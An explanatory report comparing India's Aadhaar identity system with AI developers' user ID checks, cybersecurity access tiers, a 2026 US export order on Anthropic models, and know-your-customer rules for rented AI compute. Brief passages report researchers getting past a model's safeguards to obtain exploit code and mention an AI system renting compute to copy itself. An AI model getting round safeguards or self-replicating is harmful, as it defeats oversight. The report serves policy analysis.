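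Chandrachud was also troubled that UIDAI ran the system, investigated problems with it and handled complaints about itself. A court could hear a criminal case under the Act only if UIDAI brought the complaint, so someone whose data an official had sold couldn't start one. The majority agreed that Parliament should let victims complain directly, but it didn't think the lack of an independent regulator invalidated the Act. UIDAI also depended on closed-source software from a foreign company, though it has since reduced that dependence by developing Bharat ABIS.

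On exclusion, he argued that biometric matching is probabilistic and that "dignity and the rights of individuals" can't depend on probabilities. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any identity check, since a clerk comparing a face with a photograph also makes mistakes. His argument is stronger if he meant that a person shouldn't lose food because a machine is wrong and nobody at the shop can overrule it.

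His remedy would have given Parliament a year to pass a law that met his objections. During that year, UIDAI would have had to keep the data without using it. If Parliament hadn't passed such a law by then, UIDAI would have had to destroy the data.

### Facts the majority accepted

Critics can fairly say that the majority trusted UIDAI and the government too much on questions of fact. The clearest example is its belief, according to the official summary, that there was "no possibility" of obtaining a duplicate Aadhaar. But UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicates by November 2019, about one for every 2,600 numbers issued by the previous March. Although that is a small share, a court that assumes there will be no errors has no reason to ask what happens to the people they affect.

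The majority also repeated UIDAI's claim that its biometrics were 99.76 per cent accurate, and reasoned that 99.76 per cent of beneficiaries would suffer if the project ended. This doesn't follow, because most of them had received benefits before Aadhaar and could presumably have received them by some other means if it ended.

The accuracy figure is hard to reconcile with the evidence. The petitioners pointed out that even a failure rate of 0.232 per cent would be alarming with more than 1.1 billion people enrolled. That rate would affect about 2.6 million people. The 6 per cent failure rate for fingerprints in UIDAI's own table would affect about 66 million, though that may include people who succeeded on a retry.

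The summary also states that most benefits require only one verification and a few require one a year, but ration shops in Jharkhand were checking fingerprints every month. The difference matters for the balancing step because someone with worn fingers faces far more risk from twelve checks a year than from one.

Bhushan saw no evidence that more people had failed to receive benefits since the Act came into force. But UIDAI kept no data on denials of service, so the lack of evidence wasn't very informative. It would have been more reasonable to ask the government to collect that data before drawing a conclusion.

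The savings claims had a similar weakness. The argument that Aadhaar was necessary relied on past fraud, but the majority needed to know how much of that fraud involved false identities. The randomised trial in Jharkhand measured this for one state, but its results appeared only after the judgment.

The majority did tell the government to provide for people whose authentication failed, and judges have limited means of auditing a biometric system. But the majority could have made its approval depend on better evidence, for example by requiring UIDAI to publish how many people were being turned away.

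### How companies got back in

Parliament responded in 2019 with the Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act, which replaced Section 57 with narrower routes for private use. Under Section 4 of the amended Act, UIDAI can let an organisation authenticate people if the organisation meets UIDAI's privacy and security standards. A law made by Parliament must also permit the check, or the central government must have approved its purpose as in the interest of the State.

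The amendment made authentication for these services voluntary. A company has to tell customers about other ways to identify themselves, and it can't refuse them service for declining to use Aadhaar. The amendment also changed the telegraph and money-laundering laws so that phone companies and banks could offer Aadhaar as one option. The Court had objected to compulsory linking in both industries, and a voluntary check authorized by statute avoids its most obvious objections.

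The 2019 Act, as published in the official Gazette of India, also legally recognized offline verification. This route has always been much more open. The 2021 authentication regulations, as published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, let "any entity desirous of undertaking offline verification" do so, with no test of whether its business serves the interest of the State.

The government used its new power to approve purposes for online authentication when it issued the Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance Rules of 2020. The rules covered the use of digital platforms for good governance, the protection of welfare money, and innovation and the spread of knowledge. At first, only government bodies could apply.

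On 31 January 2025, the electronics ministry amended the rules so that private organisations can also apply for permission to use Aadhaar authentication (Mondaq, *Aadhaar Authentication for Private Entities*). The ministry also added another purpose, to make residents' lives easier and give them better access to services. The announcement mentioned e-commerce, travel, tourism, hospitality and health (PIB, 2025).

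UIDAI's *Standard Operating Procedure for submission and approval of proposals* (2025) includes a list of possible uses that shows how widely private use of Aadhaar could spread. It suggests that airlines might authenticate people who book tickets, that taxi apps might authenticate their passengers, and that hospitals, pharmaceutical companies and online shops might use Aadhaar to record staff attendance. An employer may offer another way to clock in, but employees who want to keep their jobs may not feel free to ask for it.

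It is unclear whether the 2025 rules would survive a legal challenge. In their favour, each check now has a statute behind it, people can refuse, and the government examines each proposed use. Section 57 had none of these protections. But Parliament only gave the government a general power; it never decided that taxi apps should check passengers' identities. The government used that power to approve purposes so broad that almost any consumer business could claim to serve one. The commercial profiling that worried the judges in 2018 is also still possible once a company has a customer's e-KYC record. The rules are probably easiest to defend for yes-or-no checks with a real alternative, and hardest where a company collects full e-KYC data from people with little practical choice.

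Data protection law could reduce the risk of profiling. In 2018, the majority was partly reassured by a draft bill that would have required consent to be free, informed, specific and open to withdrawal. Parliament didn't pass a general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, until 2023, and the government issued detailed rules under it only in November 2025. Private use under the 2019 amendment therefore went ahead for its first several years without the general law the majority had expected.

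UIDAI now presents offline verification as a way for companies to collect less data, in line with the 2023 Act. Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026) reports that the Aadhaar Act doesn't permit organisations to keep photocopies of Aadhaar as proof that they checked someone's identity, though several still do.

Compulsory public use and voluntary private use have become harder to tell apart in practice. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, reports that from 1 October 2026 households need a biometric check to buy subsidised cooking gas. The Supreme Court acknowledged in 2018 that enrolment becomes virtually compulsory for anyone who wants such benefits. Once nearly everyone has a number for that reason, a company that offers Aadhaar as an option can expect most customers to use it.

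Some governments do offer alternatives. In November 2026, Delhi made Aadhaar authentication voluntary for its new citizen data platform and agreed to accept voter cards and driving licences instead. According to Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026), the city's IT department has to tell people about these options, which is useful because people who don't know they can refuse are unlikely to do so.

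### What approval involves now

Suppose an online pharmacy wants to use Aadhaar to authenticate its customers. It has to be a company incorporated and registered in India. It starts by choosing one of the approved purposes and explaining why it needs Aadhaar; the application form lists reasons such as preventing impersonation or fraud. The pharmacy also has to describe another way for customers to identify themselves, such as a passport or voter card.

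The application goes to the ministry responsible for that line of business, here the health ministry. If the health ministry thinks the proposal serves an approved purpose and is in the interest of the State, it recommends the proposal to the electronics ministry, which reviews it and sends it to UIDAI to examine. If UIDAI is satisfied, the electronics ministry authorises the health ministry to publish a notice in the official gazette. Any of the three bodies can hold up the application, and the procedure sets no deadlines.

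After that, the pharmacy can become a requesting entity or work through an existing one. To become one, it has to satisfy UIDAI that its finances and management are sound, a check that TaxGuru traces to a December 2024 change in the regulations. UIDAI's *AUA KUA Onboarding Process Application Form and Audit Compliance Checklists* also requires a signed agreement, a bank guarantee from private applicants and a security audit by an approved auditor. An applicant that UIDAI has penalised is ineligible for five years.

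In September 2026, UIDAI tried to make this easier. Business Standard's *UIDAI announces 5 initiatives to make Aadhaar services more accessible* (2026) describes a new version of the application portal and a "LITE" scheme that lets organisations needing relatively few checks use an existing requesting entity's equipment instead of building their own. This lowers their technical costs, but the scheme is open only to eligible organisations, and companies still need the government's approval.

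Financial companies have a separate route under the money-laundering law, and there too the government approves firms individually. In May 2026, it approved five firms, including Groww Mutual Fund and ICICI Securities, after consulting UIDAI and the securities regulator (Gazette of India, 2026). An AI developer or cloud provider could use this route only if the money-laundering law also covered its business.

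### Could an AI or cloud company get approval?

The published procedure doesn't exclude an application from an AI company. UIDAI's list of possible sectors doesn't mention AI or cloud computing, but the sectors listed are only examples, and an AI company could plausibly claim to support innovation and the spread of knowledge. The applicant would have to be an Indian company, so a foreign developer would probably apply through its Indian subsidiary. The electronics ministry seems the natural sponsor, in which case it would recommend the application and then review it.

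A developer may find it harder to show that the check is in the interest of the State. It could argue that it wants to keep banned users from returning, or to know who is using a model with dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. Fraud prevention is an accepted reason on the application form. But most approved purposes help residents get services, while the developer would use the check to decide whom to turn away. A ministry might well accept this for a few high-risk capabilities, but it would be harder to justify for ordinary uses such as help with an essay.

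The applicant must also declare that it will run its authentication software on its own premises or on an approved government cloud. A cloud provider could perhaps use one of its own Indian data centres. A developer that rents all its servers from a commercial cloud would need to set up separate equipment or work through an existing requesting entity.

Even with approval, the company wouldn't get the full benefit of Aadhaar's deduplication, because it would have to accept other documents from people who preferred not to use Aadhaar. Someone who lost an account verified with Aadhaar could open a second with a passport, and the two checks would have no token in common.

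Guaranteeing one account per person conflicts with keeping Aadhaar voluntary, because anyone with another identity document could use it to open a second account. An AI company couldn't solve this by requiring Aadhaar in its terms of service, since that is roughly what the Supreme Court struck down in 2018. Parliament could pass a law requiring Aadhaar for certain AI services, but the law would have to pass the proportionality test.

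Offline verification is much easier to get. The company would have to register with UIDAI, but it would not need a ministry's sponsorship or a gazette notice. This would suit a developer that only wanted to confirm a user's name or age, but it would be less useful for keeping out banned users because it doesn't provide a token.

The version of Aadhaar that is easiest for an Indian AI company to get is therefore the worst at detecting repeat accounts. The company needs several approvals to use the stronger version, and customers can still decline it.

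## Identity checks by AI developers on users of their models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ask some customers to verify their identity by photographing an official ID and taking a selfie. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and checks the images. Both companies have a stricter process for people who want help with sensitive cybersecurity work.

### OpenAI

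OpenAI announced its ID checks in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. The checks apply to certain models, features and programmes. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* states that a customer may face an identity check, a business check or both.

For the business check, a company gives its legal name, its address and a description of how it uses or plans to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the employee filling in the form can act for the company. It may compare the answers with official business or tax records. This helps establish that the company exists, which Aadhaar can't do.

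The identity check requires a physical photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence, national identity card or residence permit. The ID must come from a country that OpenAI supports.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block someone who tries to verify more. This is the closest either company comes to Aadhaar's rule of one number per person, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it recognises someone who has verified before. If it compared document numbers, someone could verify once with a passport and again with a driving licence. Comparing names and dates of birth would catch that person, but it would also block some people who share both with an earlier user. OpenAI could also search past selfies, but in UIDAI's tests a search by face alone missed most duplicates.

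The rule also inconveniences honest customers. A freelance developer who works for two companies can verify only one of them, so the other has to find someone else to verify it.

If a check fails, OpenAI's staff can't override the result or give details of the decision. The customer can try again or appeal only if the notice offers that option. Customers who fail keep the access they already had.

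### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar described a narrower policy. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote that the change affects a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. Both descriptions could be true if Anthropic has reserved the right to check users in more cases than it does, but they leave users unsure what will trigger a check.

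The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* lists the data Anthropic may collect under its policy, depending on the method: an image of the ID and the details on it, a photo or video of the face, a template of the face's geometry, and the result of the check. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and covers only consumer accounts. Business customers have separate terms.

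Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them, though its help page doesn't list the retention period. Anthropic's staff can view a record on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the images itself or use them to train its models.

Users who fail the check get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic for help through a form. Those who think Anthropic wrongly banned them can appeal through a separate form. The check can itself lead to a ban if the document reveals a rule violation. In June 2026, Anthropic's list of possible reasons for a ban after verification included being under 18 and having opened the account from an unsupported location. The only example in the version from November is repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms.

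### Stricter checks for cybersecurity

A request to find a software vulnerability may come from someone who has to fix it or from an attacker. Developers therefore train their models to refuse many such requests, which frustrates security professionals. OpenAI responded with Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, which makes some models refuse less often for people and organisations that OpenAI has approved.

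The programme has two tiers. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue for work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply if they are at least 18. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, such as authorised attacks on a company's own systems, and is generally available only to organisations. An organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs further approval. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access.

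Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and a review of other signals, such as the condition of their device. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has also required them to have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret sign-in code that nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI checks the model of each key when the user registers it, and doesn't accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager.

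The ID check connects a real person to the account, and the key protects the account at each login. Aadhaar also separates enrolment from authentication, but it uses the same fingerprints for both. A key works just as well for someone with worn fingertips, and its owner can replace it if it is stolen. But the owner can lend it to a colleague, which is much harder with a fingerprint.

A user who has lost every way of signing in to her OpenAI account needs a recovery key that she saved earlier, and then has to wait 48 hours. If she has also lost the key, she may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't bypass the protection. A bank could perhaps ask her to bring her passport to a branch, but OpenAI has no branches, and staff who could override the rules would be an obvious target for impostors.

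Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) works in a similar way, with tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense. Anthropic considers what the applicant does, whether it can confirm who they are, and whether someone could divert the model's capabilities or force the applicant to hand over access. It aims to reply within seven business days. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government.

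Many organisations use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They still apply to Anthropic for approval, and prove that they control their cloud account by linking it to Anthropic's verification portal. One approval can then cover several sellers, so a customer doesn't have to prove its identity to each.

Through these programmes, the companies try to establish whether users are qualified, which Aadhaar leaves to others. A passport can't show that someone is a security researcher, so both companies ask applicants about their work and judge the answers themselves. Outsiders can't easily assess these judgments because neither company's help page gives the number of applicants or the share refused.

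### How the checks compare with Aadhaar

| | Aadhaar | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per person? | UIDAI searches the whole register for each new adult's biometrics | One account or organisation per person, by a method OpenAI doesn't describe | Help page sets no limit |
| Data collected | Ten fingerprints, two irises, a face and basic personal details | Image of an ID, and a selfie if requested | Image of an ID and its details, and possibly a selfie and face template |
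| If the check fails | Rules require another way to identify the person | Retry or appeal if offered; staff can't override the result | Several attempts, then a help form |
| Basis for the check | An Act of Parliament, plus government approval for most private companies | The company's own conditions of access | The company's own conditions of access |

The AI companies collect fewer biometrics than UIDAI, but they collect more than a company would get from an Aadhaar authentication. Persona gets a picture of the user's passport, including the passport number, date of birth and photograph, and a thief could try to use that picture elsewhere. If a user verifies their identity with both OpenAI and Anthropic, Persona may collect the same passport and face twice.

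Persona is in a somewhat similar position to UIDAI because it handles identity checks for many unrelated companies. In principle, it could recognise one person across several of them. Anthropic says its contracts allow its partners to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. UIDAI's equivalent limits are set by statute, and the Supreme Court of India has reviewed them.

In 2018, India's Supreme Court struck down Aadhaar checks that rested only on a contract. Both AI companies also make their checks a condition of using certain services, but the legal positions are otherwise hard to compare. The court was ruling on companies' use of a state register that many people had to join to get welfare. A company that asks for a passport before selling a product intrudes less, provided customers can realistically go elsewhere. That will be harder if every leading developer asks for one.

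Privacy law still limits what the companies can do. PPC Land points out that European data protection law gives biometric data special protection and that an Illinois law covers templates of facial geometry.

### Why digital IDs don't work

OpenAI refuses mobile driving licences and digital ID cards, and Anthropic refuses digital and mobile IDs of any kind. These IDs would often reveal the least about a user. An Indian user with the new Aadhaar app can choose which details to share from her signed credential, but neither company will accept it. She has to photograph a physical document instead, which reveals everything printed on it.

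The help pages don't give a reason. The most likely one is that both companies check photographs, and a photograph of a phone screen is easy to fake. That makes sense for the current process, but a company could accept digital credentials without photographs by checking the issuer's digital signature.

Governments issue digital IDs in different formats, and a company would have to register with UIDAI before it could accept the Aadhaar credential. Proof of age alone also wouldn't reveal repeat accounts. But these obstacles don't explain why a company would refuse digital IDs when it only needs to know that a user is an adult.

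### Complaints about refusals and about Persona

Some developers say OpenAI's check has wrongly shut them out. One in India wrote that he had paid for credits and then submitted his taxpayer card and three selfies, but the system rejected him and didn't offer another attempt. Others said their links to Persona expired before they could finish and support staff couldn't renew them. A few said they couldn't verify a second organisation because they had used the same ID within the previous 90 days.

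These are individual reports, mostly written in anger, and nobody outside the companies can tell how common the problem is. A few dozen complaints could mean a failure rate of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, depending on how many people tried to verify. Some of the complaints are old, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults behind them. UIDAI, by contrast, had to give a court some statistics on failures, though they were poor.

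OpenAI said it had found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue. It removed access from the affected accounts and apologised. The users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI hasn't said how many people this affected, or whether the fault had let in people who shouldn't have passed.

A wrongful refusal by an AI company usually does much less harm than one at a ration shop. A developer who is refused one model can often use another, whereas Olasi, the Jharkhand widow, had only one ration dealer. But a small firm that has built its product on a particular model could lose its income. The difference in harm will probably shrink as more jobs come to involve these models.

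Critics also object to what happens to the documents. *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes terms under which Persona destroys face scans once verification is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with the company. The post infers that Persona keeps the ID images indefinitely, but that isn't in the quoted terms. It also points out that Persona's customers can retrieve ID images through its software, so OpenAI could obtain them, though this doesn't show that OpenAI does.

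The post also argues that the checks won't work. Its writer believes OpenAI introduced them to stop rivals from training their own models on its models' answers, and says a determined rival could pay someone else to pass the check or use a stolen account. That objection is fair if the checks have to stop a well-funded state, but they could still be worthwhile if they make opening hundreds of accounts slower and more expensive.

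Another forum user, who admitted they weren't a lawyer, suggested that the checks break European law because consent isn't free when a company withholds a model from anyone who refuses a face scan. The argument resembles the worry about e-KYC in India, and it seems strongest for customers who paid for a service before the check appeared.

Another dispute arose when code from Persona's platform became publicly visible. The code reportedly showed that the platform could run 269 kinds of check, compare faces with watchlists and file reports of suspicious activity with US agencies. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied that the company had any surveillance role and said the exposed code was harmless and there had been no breach. Banks have to file such reports, so it isn't surprising that a company serving them would build the feature. The code doesn't show which features Persona uses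 for AI companies. Even so, Discord, a chat service that had been testing Persona for age checks, dropped it within weeks.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, the US government asked Anthropic to make a distinction that it couldn't make in time with its identity checks.

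At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening but kept its other models available.

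The government used export law, which it also uses to control where advanced chips go. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) identifies the authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, called a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

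The order came in an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't have to. Members of both parties criticised the agency's approach, and the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained about making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. India's Supreme Court had a related objection to linking SIM cards to Aadhaar by circular. Unlike the circular, the American order had a statute behind it, but the public couldn't read the order's terms or the reasons for it.

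According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

The immediate cause was apparently a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this wasn't dangerous, because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models,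 so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic's first statement said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". On 30 June it explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". With several months' notice, Anthropic could have asked users for passports and kept serving those who proved they were American, but it couldn't have checked many people in a few hours, however good its system was.

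Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. At UIDAI's peak rate of a million applications a day, checking even 100 million users would take more than three months. Software can read a passport faster than an enrolment centre can take ten fingerprints, but many users wouldn't have had a passport to hand, and some would have refused to show it.

The documents that Anthropic accepts are also a poor guide to nationality. A US driving licence doesn't prove that its holder is American, because foreign residents can get one. Aadhaar would have failed for the same reason, since it is also open to foreign residents. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough either, because the order covered foreigners in the United States.

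Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, noted that a company may build a model into its own tools, so that employees and contractors use it without logging in to Anthropic. Anthropic might then know which company is paying but not whether the user is a foreign national. Only the customer could find that out, and the firm advised companies to identify which of their foreign staff could reach the models, directly or indirectly.

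Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models on for a few organisations that already knew their employees' nationalities. But it would have had to rely on their word, and a mistake could have put it in breach of the order. It could be certain of complying only by switching the models off completely.

### How the controls ended

The first relaxation came two weeks later, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to named organisations without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the letter, which also covered those organisations' foreign employees and so avoided the nationality problem. In effect, the government now considered whether it trusted a user's employer instead of whether the user was American. That is much easier to check, but it doesn't help individuals or small firms unknown to officials.

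On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

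Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before release. It also promised to tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced honest users too.

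Neither list includes a promise to check users' nationality. The government was concerned about who might use the models, but the published terms mostly deal with what the models will do and what Anthropic will report. This may be more practical, since a safeguard applies to every user, including someone using another person's passport. But if the government issued a similar order, a developer without nationality records would face the same choice Anthropic did in June.

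Such an order is quite possible. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request.

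## Customer checks on rented AI compute

The June 2026 order concerned finished models. The US government also restricts who may use the chips that train and run them. Since 19 November 2026, it has required data centres abroad to look into who owns the companies renting those chips. These checks resemble a bank's much more than Aadhaar's, because the customer is usually a company.

### Why check at the data centre

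Compute providers are a convenient place to check because there are few of them, so a government can have them check their customers instead of finding every AI developer itself. Egan and Heim note that the computing power used to train AI models had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, so most developers couldn't afford their own data centres and rented from companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Providers also meter each customer's use to bill for it, and they can stop the service.

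*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments already use airlines in this way. An airline must keep records of its passengers, verify their identities and refuse boarding to some.

The comparison fails for the largest AI companies, several of which own their data centres or have an exclusive partnership with a provider. When Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no customer to identify. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, but the useful part would then be the record of what the company did, since its identity is already known.

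A check on compute also misses small models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models needing little computing power already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They would leave these to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch every model would burden the whole industry and produce too much information to be useful.

### The scheme Egan and Heim proposed

In 2023, no US law required cloud providers to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks only for customers who bought enough computing to train a leading model.

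The threshold would be a total number of arithmetic operations, which a provider can work out from its bills. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 1,000 hours has bought a million chip-hours, or at most about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then leading models. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any customer this large could manage some paperwork, and only a handful of models would have reached the threshold. The government would review the threshold regularly. It could lower the threshold if better algorithms reduced the computing needed to produce the same model, or raise it if defences against misuse improved. Providers would keep a running total of each customer's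 computing and begin the check before the customer reached the threshold.

The provider would then ask for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members. It would identify the beneficial owners and check all this information against government registries in the United States and abroad. Egan and Heim expected this to be fairly easy, because a company has usually given the same information to its bank. They also mention that an AI system acting on its own might try to rent computing power to copy itself, which is a less familiar reason to insist on a real legal entity.

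The customer would explain in general terms what the computing was for, and the provider would watch for signs that this was untrue. For example, a company that said it was running a chatbot might order chips networked in the way training requires. Such signs aren't conclusive, and some providers sell "confidential computing", in which the provider can't see the customer's data. Egan and Heim didn't want to require these providers to make the data visible to themselves, partly because customers would object strongly.

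Providers would have to report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include:

- an owner or director with strong links to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- large data transfers to or from such a country
- a request for far more computing than today's best models need

Providers would also keep records of whom they had served or refused. They would need a government licence to serve customers on the US Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export restrictions. Egan and Heim didn't propose a ban on all Chinese customers. They thought this would push China towards its own chips or other suppliers, and that the government would learn more by watching what Chinese customers rented.

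Egan and Heim wanted a new team in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. For comparison, they cited the Treasury's financial crime unit, whose proposed 2024 budget was $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. They also wanted providers to share information about customers, since a customer could buy a little compute from each of several companies and stay below the threshold at each one. US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing such information, so they asked the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

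### More jobs for providers

Heim and colleagues, including Egan, extended the idea a year later. They proposed four roles for compute providers, and identifying customers is only part of one of them.

| Role | What the provider would do |
|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft, and large AI services from attack |
| Record keeper | Keep basic records of how much computing each customer used |
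| Verifier | Confirm who customers are and some facts about what they are running |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules |

Verifying what customers do with rented compute is the provider's most ambitious role. Heim and colleagues argue that billing and basic technical data are probably enough to tell whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. But a provider can't tell what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that future forms of confidential computing will let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

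These roles go well beyond UIDAI's. A compute provider in all four roles would identify customers, observe their activity and impose penalties. Heim and colleagues recognise that this is seriously difficult to balance against privacy and confidentiality.

### US rules before November 2026

For years, US export law let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't import, as long as the chips were in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, advised that supplying computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its rules. BIS repeated this advice in 2014.

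The US government first tried to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, through a presidential order of January 2021 and a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, as Heim and colleagues describe it, providers would run a customer identification programme for foreigners and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to include American customers too, since an American company could just as easily produce a dangerous model. The proposed rule doesn't seem to have led to a general duty, because members of Congress were still trying to create one in June 2026.

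Since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig, export law has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, wherever the company itself is located. A Chinese firm couldn't avoid the restriction by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could still rent them.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a much broader system, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group, and it added controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). An analysis on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, describes a certification under the rule that also covered access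 through rented infrastructure.

Industry and US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. This left some companies unsure which older restrictions still applied. In guidance on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the test based on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent still applied because it predated the rule.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

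BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancels the Diffusion Rule and applies the ownership test to rented computing. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately and the public can comment afterwards. Its main provision on data centres is section 744.24 of the export regulations.

Under the section, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

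The licence applies to the chips, although some news reports describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley Rein thinks the old position on cloud computing survives in a narrower form. Because the rule is about exports and transfers abroad, it probably doesn't cover chips in a US data centre that have never left the country, even if the customer is Chinese.

A data centre that finds Chinese customers after its chips arrive still needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a change of use also requires a licence, even for someone who took no part in the original sale. The rule also covers US chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

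The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For the H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An official figure leads to a similar result. In January 2026, BIS (2026) put Nvidia's H200, a later chip, in a group with a TPP below 21,000. About 571 chips with a TPP of 21,000 would reach the threshold, so it would take more H200s than that.

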